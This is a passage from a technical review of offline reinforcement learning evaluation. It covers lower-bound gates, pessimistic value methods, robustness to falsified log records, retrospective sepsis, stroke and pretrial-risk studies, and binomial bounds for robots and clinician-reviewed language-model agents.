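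The right-hand side is always negative, so the theorem limits how much worse the policy can be but cannot guarantee an improvement. The bound is also loose at the thresholds used in practice. Sharma and colleagues set N to 50 for intensive-care records. In the small example, that threshold would allow a loss of 3.1, although no return can exceed 3.

The simulations of Decision Points RL are more encouraging. In one, a common action leads to good results through many different states, each rare in the log. A method that penalises rarely visited states avoids this action, even though the log has plenty of evidence that it works. Decision Points RL can use that evidence because it averages the complete returns that followed the action.

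Another test used a 10×10 grid and logs of 10 to 500 trajectories from a "careless" expert. This expert acted perfectly except in a few states, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. Decision Points RL matched the other methods on average return and had a better average over the worst 5% of outcomes. The method of Laroche and colleagues did much worse when it had to estimate the expert's action probabilities.

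A method that changes few decisions is well suited to an expert who is nearly always right but makes the same few mistakes. The paper also gives no count of false deployments. If the average of the worst 5% of runs is above the baseline, fewer than 5% of runs fell below it, but if that average is below the baseline, the number of runs that did can't be worked out from it.

### Whether neural networks' pessimistic values are lower bounds

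Researchers have built pessimism into neural-network learning in several ways. Chatterjee describes three well-known methods:

- CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log.
- MOPO learns a model of the environment and subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain, for example where several networks disagree.
- MOReL also learns a model, but sends any simulated trajectory that leaves the region covered by the log to an "unknown" state from which it cannot return.

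CQL, MOPO and MOReL could each produce a true lower bound under the right conditions. CQL would have to lower its value estimates enough to offset every relevant overestimate. MOPO's penalty would have to be large enough to offset the effect of its model's errors. MOReL would have to identify every situation where its model is unreliable and give the unknown state a low enough value. In practice, the user controls the strength of the pessimism with a tuning parameter, and a setting that produces good policies does not necessarily produce a bound with a known error rate.

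Ensembles show why it helps to know the true value. An ensemble trains several networks on the same log, averages their value estimates and subtracts κ times their standard deviation to get a lower bound. Chatterjee uses five networks and κ = 1.5. If the five estimates had independent, normally distributed errors that averaged zero, the bound would exceed the true value only about 1.4% of the time. But networks with the same design and data can share an error, which their disagreement does not reveal. If a shared error also raised all five estimates by twice their usual standard deviation, the bound would be too high about 80% of the time.

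The experimental evidence is mixed. *Know what it does not know* (Smit, 2021) compared a pessimistic ensemble with ordinary value learning on simplified versions of the games Space Invaders and Breakout. At every level of randomness in the logged play, ordinary learning overestimated its policy's return on average, while the ensemble did not. These results are averages over three training runs, so they do not give an error rate. A version of the ensemble for continuous actions became unstable during training on two datasets from a simulated walking robot.

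Chatterjee's ensemble likewise did well in one test and badly in another. With about 15,000 records from a grid of 36 states, the explicit pessimistic method earned an average return of 0.63, compared with 0.32 for copying the log and −0.20 for value learning without pessimism. In the pole-balancing task mentioned earlier, with a log of 3,030 records, the neural-network version briefly came close to the maximum score and then deteriorated. It finished at 200.5, below even the 284.1 for value learning without pessimism.

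Disagreement between the networks rose as performance fell, so it could serve as a warning to stop training. However, Chatterjee detected the decline by running the policy in the simulator, which a clinic with only logged data could not do. Chatterjee also does not report how often the pessimistic values exceeded the true ones.

Newer methods adjust the amount of pessimism instead of fixing it. *UNIQ* (2026) does this with conformal calibration, which generally sets a margin from errors observed on separate data. It subtracts a multiple of ensemble disagreement from the estimated value of each next state and calls the result a lower confidence bound. This pessimism also affects the policy, which copies logged actions and gives more weight to those whose estimated value is high relative to the value of the state. Lowering the state's value increases those weights, so the policy stays closer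 to the log where coverage is poor. That may make the policy safer even if the value is not a valid bound.

*Calibration* can also mean that predictions are right on average. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states with similar predicted values and checks whether the predictions match, on average, the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state. If the predicted value for a group is 0.8 but that sum averages 0.7, the method corrects the prediction. The correction does not assume realisability or Bellman completeness.

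This check is useful, but it does not produce a lower bound. Predictions can be correct on average within a group while being too high for half of its states. A gate would still have to subtract a margin for sampling error and for differences within each group.

For now, it is safest to treat the pessimistic values of neural-network methods as penalties that help find good policies. The neural-network versions of Rothfuss and colleagues' HAMBO come closest to a measured lower bound, but their tests had too few repetitions to establish an error rate. A policy from any of these methods should therefore pass a separate test before deployment.

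### Tuning without trial runs

Published results can make offline learning look easier than it is, because researchers often try many settings, run the resulting policies in the simulator and report the best. Someone with only logged data cannot do this. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews several responses to this problem, including work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov that shows how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of trial runs allowed.

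Choosing settings from the log alone requires a score that predicts real performance. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method called TOReL and tests its score on 28 tuning tasks. The score had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of them. On ten tasks, the paper also compared it with existing ways of estimating a policy's value:

| Score used for tuning | Tasks with a strong, significant correlation, out of 10 |
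|---|---|
| TOReL | 6 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates values by repeated regression | 4 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 1 |
| Importance weighting | 1 |
| DualDICE, which estimates how often the policy visits each situation | 0 |

TOReL leads fitted Q-evaluation by only two tasks. It also lacked a strong correlation on ten of the 28 tasks, and a user with only a log would not know whether their own problem resembled one of those ten. A high correlation helps only with ranking policies, but a deployment gate requires an accurate estimate of the value itself.

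*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses a simpler score to tune agents that decide how long buses should wait at stops. It selects the settings for which the learning algorithm's own network predicts the highest average value at the end of training. Some of the resulting policies kept buses more evenly spaced than an agent trained online. But this score favors overestimation, because a network that wrongly predicts excellent results will rank first. A lower bound on held-out data would be a better check if the analyst tests only the selected policy or corrects for testing several.

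### When some records are false

The experiments so far used accurate logs. Real logs contain errors, for example when software misreads a doctor's notes, a sensor fails or someone sets up an insulin pump incorrectly. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied the worst case, in which someone deliberately adds false records that favour a bad policy. ("Seldonian" algorithms are those designed to limit the probability of undesirable behaviour.)

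The simulations used a 3×3 grid and a diabetes simulator, with logs of 1,500 genuine records. The target policy was worse than the behaviour policy in both tasks, with a value of 0.728 against 0.797 on the grid and 0.145 against 0.218 in the diabetes simulator. The lower bound was averaged over 750 trials for each number of false records added to the log. With self-normalised weights, one false record lifted the average bound above the baseline. With ordinary importance weights, it took 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged log. With more false records than this, the worse policy passed the gate almost every time.

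A self-normalised estimate is a weighted average, so one record with a far larger weight than the others can almost determine it. The ordinary estimate looks more robust mainly because Hoeffding's penalty is large. If b is the largest possible weighted return, k false records can raise the average of n genuine ones by about bk/(n + k). The penalty is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))). When b is very large, the genuine records have little effect and b cancels from the comparison. With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the false records then raise the average by more than the penalty once k reaches 49, which explains why the figure was the same in both tasks.

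With fewer false records, the gate rejects the bad policy, but its bound is so low that it would reject good policies too. A larger log does not help much, because the number of false records needed to get the bad policy accepted grows only with the square root of the log's size. With 100,000 genuine records, about 390 false ones would be enough, or 0.4% of the log.

To measure this vulnerability, Ozisik and Thomas define *α-security*. Suppose a policy is worse than the baseline and someone adds k false records in any way they like. A gate is α-secure if the policy's chance of passing is still below δ after the analyst raises the required level by α. A smaller α therefore means a more robust gate. For ordinary importance weights and Hoeffding's inequality, a sufficient value is

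α = w_max × [ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k) ]

where w_max is the largest possible weight. With 1,500 genuine records, 49 false ones and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 0.032. Direct trials of the target policy have a weight of 1, so a gate that used them would need an extra margin of only 0.032. If the largest weight is 100, the formula gives 3.2, which is useless when no policy can be worth more than 1.

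Self-normalised weights make the weighted returns depend on one another, so Hoeffding's guarantee no longer applies and a different definition is needed. Ozisik and Thomas require only that, after the analyst raises the threshold by α, the bad policy is no more likely to pass with the false records than it was with the original log and threshold.

Their defence, Panacea, caps every weight. The user chooses an acceptable α and states the largest number of false records the log might contain, and the algorithm computes the cap from these two numbers. For ordinary weights, the cap is α divided by the bracketed term in the formula above. With α = 0.1, 1,500 genuine records and up to 49 false ones, no weight may exceed about 3.1. The cut-off in Theorem 1 works similarly, but its purpose is to tighten the bound on an accurate log.

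The table shows how many false records it took to lift the average bound above the baseline in tests with up to about 150:

| Estimator and setting | Diabetes simulator | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights, no cap | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary weights, α = 1 | 53 | 55 |
| Ordinary weights, α = 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| Ordinary weights, α = 0.1 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Self-normalised weights, no cap | 1 | 1 |
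| Self-normalised weights, α = 1 | 1 | Not reached |
| Self-normalised weights, α = 0.01 | 65 | Not reached |

Panacea helped most when α was small. With α = 1, it barely improved on the ordinary estimator and did not protect the self-normalised one in the diabetes simulator. To use the guarantee, a clinic must also raise its required level by α. For example, if current practice has a value of 0.797 and α is 0.1, the new policy's lower bound must reach 0.897.

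A tight cap also makes it harder for good policies to pass. In the earlier three-meal example, a policy that always gives the larger dose has a weight of 8 on one day in eight. With the weight capped at 3.1, its estimated value cannot exceed 0.39, even if every day goes perfectly. Ozisik and Thomas tested Panacea only on policies worse than the baseline, so their results do not show how many good policies it would reject.

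The guarantee also depends on the stated limit on the number of false records. In the experiments, Panacea always received the true number, which a real user would not know. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates for the software that prepares the data. This could work for routine errors such as misread notes, but it gives no limit on the number of records someone might falsify deliberately.

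## Studies of medical and court records

Analysts can use hospital or court records to compute a lower bound on a policy's value, but they cannot check the bound against the true value because nobody has run the policy. A retrospective study can still show how wide the bound is and whether its conclusion holds when analysts make different choices.

The behaviour policy is a partial exception, because the average recorded return directly estimates its value. An estimator that gets this value wrong deserves little trust when applied to a new policy.

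### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust both many times. Most of the studies below use MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, two databases of records from a Boston hospital.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes a typical set-up. Every four hours, the policy decides whether to give fluids and vasopressors and how much of each, and the record includes whether the patient died within 90 days of entering intensive care. Patients also receive other treatments that the policy does not control, so a lower bound computed from such a log assumes that doctors will keep giving those treatments as they did before.

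Early papers made strong claims. One is titled *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, although the MIMIC-III database contains only patients whom doctors treated. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, reviews three highly cited studies of sepsis and heart disease, including the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski and colleagues (2018). Such studies claimed improvements of 10% to 32% over doctors' decisions. Two of the three used self-normalised importance weights, which medical papers call weighted importance sampling, and the third used matching. None confirmed its result with fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value by repeated regression.

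The effective sample size of a weighted estimate can be far smaller than the cohort. Analysts can compute it from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single patient has all the weight.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied self-normalised weights to 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV. The reward combined a large term for survival or death with smaller ones for changes in organ function. The researchers used 10,000 bootstrap samples to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the AI's policy and the doctors'. If such a policy recommended a single dose at each of ten decisions, and doctors gave that dose 60% of the time, only about 42 of the 6,928 patients would have received the recommended dose every time. Drawing more bootstrap samples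 would make the calculation more precise but would not increase the number of patients.

The estimate also describes what would happen if doctors always followed the recommendations. Doctors can ignore advice, so the value of giving it may be different.

Purwanti and Hasya Puspa Kasih (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, compared a learned policy with doctors' past treatment using three estimators:

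| Estimator | Doctors' policy | Learned policy | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

The learned policy scores higher in all three, but their estimates of the value of the doctors' policy differ much more than their estimates of the gain. If all three measure returns on the same scale, at least one estimate for the doctors' policy is wrong by more than four points, over six times the largest gain. Comparing these estimates with the average recorded return would show which one to distrust.

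*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) treats agreement between a doubly robust estimator and fitted Q-evaluation as more informative than either one alone. Extreme weights can spoil the doubly robust estimate, and fitted Q-evaluation can fail when it extrapolates. The MIMIC-III test set had 500 patients with about ten decisions each. With the same 60% agreement at each decision as before, about three patients' treatment would have matched a fixed recommendation throughout.

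With so few matches, agreement between the two estimators may be weak evidence that either is accurate. If hardly any records have much weight, the doubly robust estimate's correction to its model is unreliable or close to zero, and the two estimates can agree because they share the model's errors. Both are also wrong if doctors acted on information missing from the record.

*EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates its policy by simulating it in a learned model of patients, and also uses self-normalised weights to allow comparison with earlier sepsis studies. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which applies a pessimistic learning method to MIMIC-III, also reports how often its policy agrees with doctors. High agreement makes a policy easier to evaluate but does not show that its choices are better when they differ from the doctors' choices.

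### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add vasopressin if the dose gets high. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice.

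*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting AI studies, advises caution about the OVISS result because it shows a larger reduction in deaths than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the pooled risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide adds that the effect may depend on which patients receive the drug and when, so a policy that improves the timing could reduce deaths more than the trials did. The OVISS result is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, but it does not establish how many lives the policy would save.

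The sepsis studies that report intervals use them as evidence in favour of a policy. None describes a rule for deploying the policy if the lower limit exceeded a baseline.

### A gain that depended on the reward

Rhee's own study shows how such a gate could have failed. The main analysis covered 44,894 stroke patients in a registry from 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six treatments to prevent blood clots, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

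The effective sample size for importance weighting was 0.21% of the data, which for the whole cohort would mean about 94 patients. Rhee considered anything below 10% too low and used fitted Q-evaluation instead. The study tried 14 versions of the reward. The table shows the six main ones, along with the decision of a gate that requires the lower limit to be above zero:

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | Gate |
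|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | Deploy |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | Deploy |
| Three-month disability, prognosis removed | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | Reject |
| Disability and deterioration, prognosis removed from both | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | Reject |
| One-year disability | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | Deploy |
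| One-year disability, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | Reject |

Rhee argues that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were on arrival, and calls the resulting error *reward-embedded confounding*. To correct for it, Rhee predicted each patient's disability from their condition before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome, so that the reward measures whether patients did better or worse than expected.

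The experiment does not fully establish this explanation. Subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's initial condition changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so an exact evaluation of a fixed policy would give the same gain before and after the subtraction. The gain may have fallen because fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity. But the algorithm also learned a new policy from each reward, and the corrected three-month reward left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for little or no disability. The gate's decision still depended on how the analyst had scored the same outcome.

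The estimates were also unstable. Removing prognosis from the disability score alone lowered the gain from 0.0101 to −0.0065, and removing it from the deterioration penalty as well raised the gain to 0.0025. The first change is larger than any gain in the table.

The intervals are probably too narrow because the t-test treats the 15 evaluations behind each one as independent. The evaluations combine five splits of the patients with three random seeds. The seeds reuse the same patients, and the splits share most of their training data.

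A standard check for hidden confounding did not reveal the problem. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which is less reassuring than it looks because Rhee calculated it from the ratio of the gain to its standard error, using a formula that the paper describes as non-standard. The E-value therefore largely restates the p-value, and it cannot detect errors in adjusting for recorded severity.

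Even at face value, the gains were small. One point on the disability scale, the smallest difference that Rhee counts as clinically important, equals 0.167 in these units, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. Across about 450 training runs, the learning algorithm's own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Two analyses without reinforcement learning also found little or no benefit.

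### Time steps that hide the order of events

Hospital records contain events at irregular times, but most learning algorithms expect regular steps. Researchers therefore often group the data into fixed intervals, such as four hours, which can confuse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal from 10:00 until noon. A record of the average pressure and total dose from 8:00 to noon shows a vasopressor given to someone whose pressure was nearly normal.

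*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect of such grouping on a grid navigation task and in a diabetes simulator. Policies learned from the regrouped data did significantly worse in the original environment. The paper proposes three causes: regrouping creates sequences of events that never happened, distorts what the policy learns about timing, and leads to errors that accumulate over successive decisions.

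*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which reports a simulated trial, finds that standard retrospective evaluation cannot detect the distortion from regrouping records into regular time steps if the test data use the same steps. Splitting the log into training and test data doesn't help, because both sets contain the same distortion. A lower bound can therefore be correct for the regrouped data but exceed the policy's value for patients. To avoid this, analysts can evaluate the policy at the original decision times, even if the learning algorithm needs regular steps.

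### A 78% fall in estimated mortality

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They report that a learned sepsis policy reduced estimated mortality by 78%, from 6.32% to 1.38%. Their method keeps the policy close to states and treatments in the records and sets limits on low blood oxygen and low urine output.

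The mortality estimate is the share of simulated patients who die. Each simulation starts with the state of a real test patient, and the policy picks a treatment. A *nearest-neighbour* model then predicts the next state from similar cases in the database. These steps repeat until the simulated patient enters a state that counts as death or the simulation reaches its maximum length.

The result is therefore a point estimate from a model, not a lower bound on benefit. The paper gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points over five random seeds, which measures only variation between runs. If the model underestimates deaths under unusual treatments, all five runs share the error. The researchers also fitted the model to the complete dataset, so it was not independent of the test patients. They used the same kind of model to train the policy, which may have learned to exploit the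 model's errors.

The records contain little direct evidence for checking the figure. The policy's treatment was close to the doctors' in 55% of decisions. If agreement were independent across decisions, only about one patient in 160,000 would have received treatment close to the policy's at 20 decisions in a row.

The paper proves that its method is safe and nearly optimal given enough data, but the guarantee is too weak to support the mortality figure. Its error bound includes the term √(log(1/δ)/(N·h²⁸)), where N is the number of records and h is the width over which the model averages them. The exponent is 28 because the model has 13 patient features and two treatments. If the features run from 0 to 1, h is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and every stay provides 20 records, the term is about 46, and the bound multiplies it by an unspecified constant. The proof also assumes a different kind of model from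 the one in the experiments.

A fall of 78% would be extraordinary, because randomised trials have not clearly shown that vasopressin reduces deaths at all. Most likely, the model is wrong about what happens to patients who receive unusual treatment.

### Predicting the effects of doses that patients did not receive

Some researchers try to fill gaps in coverage by adding predictions of what would have happened under other treatments. Doctors can provide these *counterfactual annotations*, but their time is expensive. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. They studied hospital patients who received potassium or concentrated salt solution through a drip. A model used a summary of each patient's condition to predict the potassium or sodium level after a different dose. A fixed formula then converted the prediction into a reward.

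They also checked their estimates against real outcomes. They divided the patients into two groups and treated the dosing in one group as the target policy. The average recorded reward in that group approximates the policy's value. They then tried to predict this value from the other group's records and the annotations.

The annotations helped most when dosing differed greatly between the groups. When the groups were men and women, who received nearly the same treatment, the error was already close to zero without annotations. Adding more annotations brought diminishing returns.

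This check works only for policies that doctors already follow. The groups can also respond differently to treatment, for example if one consists of patients with kidney disease, so policy mismatch is not the only source of error.

The study measured average error and did not compute a lower bound. A gate would need a margin that also covers errors in the annotations. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method Mandyam and colleagues mention, corrects predictions by comparing them with real outcomes. But real outcomes exist only for the doses that patients received. Correcting predictions for other doses requires assuming that the language model makes similar errors on them.

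The reward function would also limit what a bound could guarantee. It equals 1 when the potassium level is in the normal range and falls slowly outside it. A level one unit below that range is dangerously low but still scores 0.92, so a policy could have a high lower bound and still leave some patients in danger.

### Changing a pretrial risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment gives judges recommendations on whether to require cash bail from people awaiting trial. It always gives the same output for the same facts, so when a person's record triggers its warning of possible violence, the log contains no outcomes for similar people assessed without the warning. This makes importance weighting impossible, however many cases there are.

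Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, looked for changes that the data could still support. They had data on 1,891 first arrests from an experiment with one judge, who saw the assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how showing the assessment affected outcomes at each risk level, with a confidence band around the estimates.
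2. Assume a limit on how much this effect can vary between people, which gives a range of possible effects for outputs that the algorithm never gave.
3. For each possible new rule, find the smallest improvement over the existing rule that is compatible with these ranges.
4. Choose the rule for which this worst-case improvement is largest.

The existing rule has an improvement of exactly zero, so the method keeps it unless another rule is better even in the worst case.

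The clearest result concerned the violence warning. The algorithm gives each person 0 to 6 points and issues a warning at 4 or more. Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 to each warning, because it can lead to unnecessary detention, and a higher loss to each new violent crime. They used 80% confidence bands, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

| Part of the algorithm | What the data supported |
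|---|---|
| Threshold for the violence warning | Raising it from 4 points to 6, if a violent crime costs no more than 7 times as much as a warning |
| Points for the violence warning | Giving less weight to violent convictions and a violent current charge, for some costs below 14 |
| Scores for missing court and for any new crime | No change, because the data were uninformative |
| Table that converts scores into bail advice | No change, because the effects were small and uncertain |

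Raising the threshold to 6 would remove 95% of the warnings. The data supported this change because showing the assessment had no clear effect on violent crime except among people with 6 points. Showing the assessment increased the use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points for people with more than 4 points, but those with 5 points did not commit correspondingly fewer violent crimes.

The other scores have six levels each, and the outputs varied too little among similar people to estimate the effect of changing them. For the bail table, the data included only three cases with a recommendation of cash bail and a new-crime score of 3. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for change does not mean the existing rule is good.

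The new threshold depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. Among people with 0 to 3 points, who never received a warning, the effect of showing the assessment hardly varied with the score. The method assumes it would not vary much more quickly among people with 4 or 5 points. This assumption could fail if the absence of a warning reassures a judge more about someone with a violent record than about someone without one. The researchers allowed the effect to vary up to ten times as fast as in the data, and the new threshold still passed at costs of up to 7. This makes the result more credible, although the limit on how fast the effect can vary still comes from observed differences between neighbouring scores.

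The formal guarantee is also weak for a dataset of this size. It limits how much worse the new rule can very probably be than the old one, and this limit shrinks as data accumulate. With 1,891 cases, δ = 0.05 and a loss of 7 per violent crime, the limit is at least 3.3 per person, equivalent to nearly half of all arrestees committing an additional violent crime. The case for the new threshold therefore depends much more on the estimated effects and the sensitivity checks than on the theorem.

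The choice of costs is political. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half of respondents considered being the victim of an assault as bad as between five days and six months in detention. If a month in detention has a cost of 1, an assault has a cost between about 1/6 and 6, which would favour a higher threshold. However, they note that a higher cost ratio may be appropriate because a warning does not always lead to detention.

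### Prospective trials

None of these studies reports a prospective trial of a learned policy that had first passed a lower-bound gate. The Dane County experiment was prospective and randomised, but it compared the existing assessment with no assessment. A trial of the new threshold would have to remove the warning for a random share of people with 4 or 5 points.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the closest clinical example, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two strategies in a random order. One recommends adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommends waiting until it reaches 0.4. (The abstract says milligrams, evidently a misprint.) The main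 outcome is death within 28 days.

The higher threshold is close to the median dose at which doctors in the OVISS data started vasopressin, and the lower one is below the learned policy's median of 0.20. Fewer deaths under the lower threshold would support the general advice to start earlier, but would not test the learned policy, which can recommend different timing for patients on the same dose.

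If 35% of patients die under current practice, a trial of this kind that randomises individuals needs about 23,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative reduction in deaths at the usual significance level. A trial that randomises whole hospitals generally needs more.

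## Test-run evidence for robots and language-model agents

Engineers can often run the target policy itself before anyone depends on it, for example by putting a robot through practice tasks or giving an agent old cases with known answers. They then don't need importance weights, because every record comes from the policy they want to deploy. If each run counts as a success or a failure, the policy's value is its success rate.

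### An exact bound for successes and failures

Hoeffding's inequality is looser than necessary for such records. If a policy succeeds with probability p in each of n independent runs, the number of successes has a binomial distribution, and the chance of k or more is

P(k or more) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. This chance rises with p. The *Clopper–Pearson* lower bound is the value of p at which it equals δ.

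The bound exceeds the true success rate only when the record is so good that the true rate would produce one at least as good with probability below δ. The chance of getting any such record is also below δ, so the guarantee holds at every sample size. For option B in the dosing example, with 70 good days in 100, the method gives a bound of 0.62, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.58.

If every run succeeds, the chance above is simply pⁿ, and the bound is δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, n clean runs therefore leave a failure rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) unexcluded:

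| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Small failure rates matter for an agent that acts often. If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The same agent would still have a 22% chance of passing 299 single-action test runs without a failure. Ruling out a 0.5% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 598 runs without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that an agent has a 95% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure takes about 58,000.

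A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 473 runs, and this agent passes 92% of the time. If the tester instead plans for 299 clean runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5%.

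### Robots in unfamiliar settings

Robot tests are slow, and researchers often report a success rate from fewer than 50 runs. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) computed lower bounds on the success rates of robots that had learned from human demonstrations and were tested in settings unlike their training. One robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. The researchers then added other objects. The robot succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another red object was in view and in 38 of 50 when none was. The 95% lower bounds were 0.035 and 0.641, so a user who required a 60% success rate could deploy the robot only where there was no other red object.

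These figures come from a randomised bound that is slightly tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Because successes come in whole numbers, the Clopper–Pearson error rate is usually below δ. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count brings the error rate to exactly δ. But 38 successes in 50 trials can then give any bound from 0.64 to 0.66, so whether the robot passes a threshold of 0.65 depends on the random draw, and an engineer could redraw until it passed. Clopper–Pearson avoids this with a slightly looser bound, which seems a good trade for deployment decisions.

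The researchers also checked the bound in simulation. They changed the colours in five manipulation tasks and computed 100 bounds for each task, each from 40 runs. The bound held in 90 to 97 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the task. The lowest figure is consistent with a correct 95% bound, which would hold in 90 or fewer repetitions on at least one of five tasks about 13% of the time. The colour changes sharply reduced success in two tasks and made little difference in the other three, and it would have been hard to predict which. A bound from one setting therefore cannot replace tests in another, even when the two look alike to a person.

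### Agents whose work a clinician may review

Organisations often let an agent handle some cases alone and send the rest to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower bound on the reliability of the agent and person combined. The study gave 16 agent systems the same 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers at or above a confidence threshold count as accepted, and a clinician reviews the others.

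If the agent handles a share c of cases and gets a share a of them right, and reviewers get a share h of the remainder right, the reliability of the whole is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

The test has four steps:

1. Split the cases at random into 375 for development and 375 for the final test.
2. On the development cases, find the threshold that sends the fewest cases to review while keeping estimated reliability at least 0.05 above the target.
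3. Freeze that threshold, apply it to the held-out cases, and replace a with its 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound.
4. Qualify the system only if the resulting bound on R reaches the target.

The main target was 0.76. No clinician reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Every result depends on that 90% figure, for which they give no statistical confidence.

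Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for example, handled 264 of the 375 held-out cases alone and got 221 right, or 83.7%. The lower bound on that rate is 0.795, so the bound on reliability is 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826. Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. Five of them show the range of results:

| System | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | 95% lower bound | Lowest reviewer success that still qualifies |
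|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.890 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 0.762 | 0.725 | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.760 |

GLM-5.2 is the clearest case for using a bound, because its estimate was above the target but its lower bound was not. Even perfect reviewers would not have made it qualify, since they would have seen only a ninth of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified without handling any cases on its own. It used only five different confidence levels, and none of them gave a suitable threshold, so its lower bound is just the assumption about reviewers.

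Without review, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on the development cases (72.5% and 72.8%), but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Its stated confidence predicted less reliably which of its answers were wrong.

Across 31 targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the extra 0.05 in the second step, compared with 46% without it. The extra 0.05 helps because a threshold that just reaches the target on development data has usually benefited from some luck, and because the final test applies a penalty.

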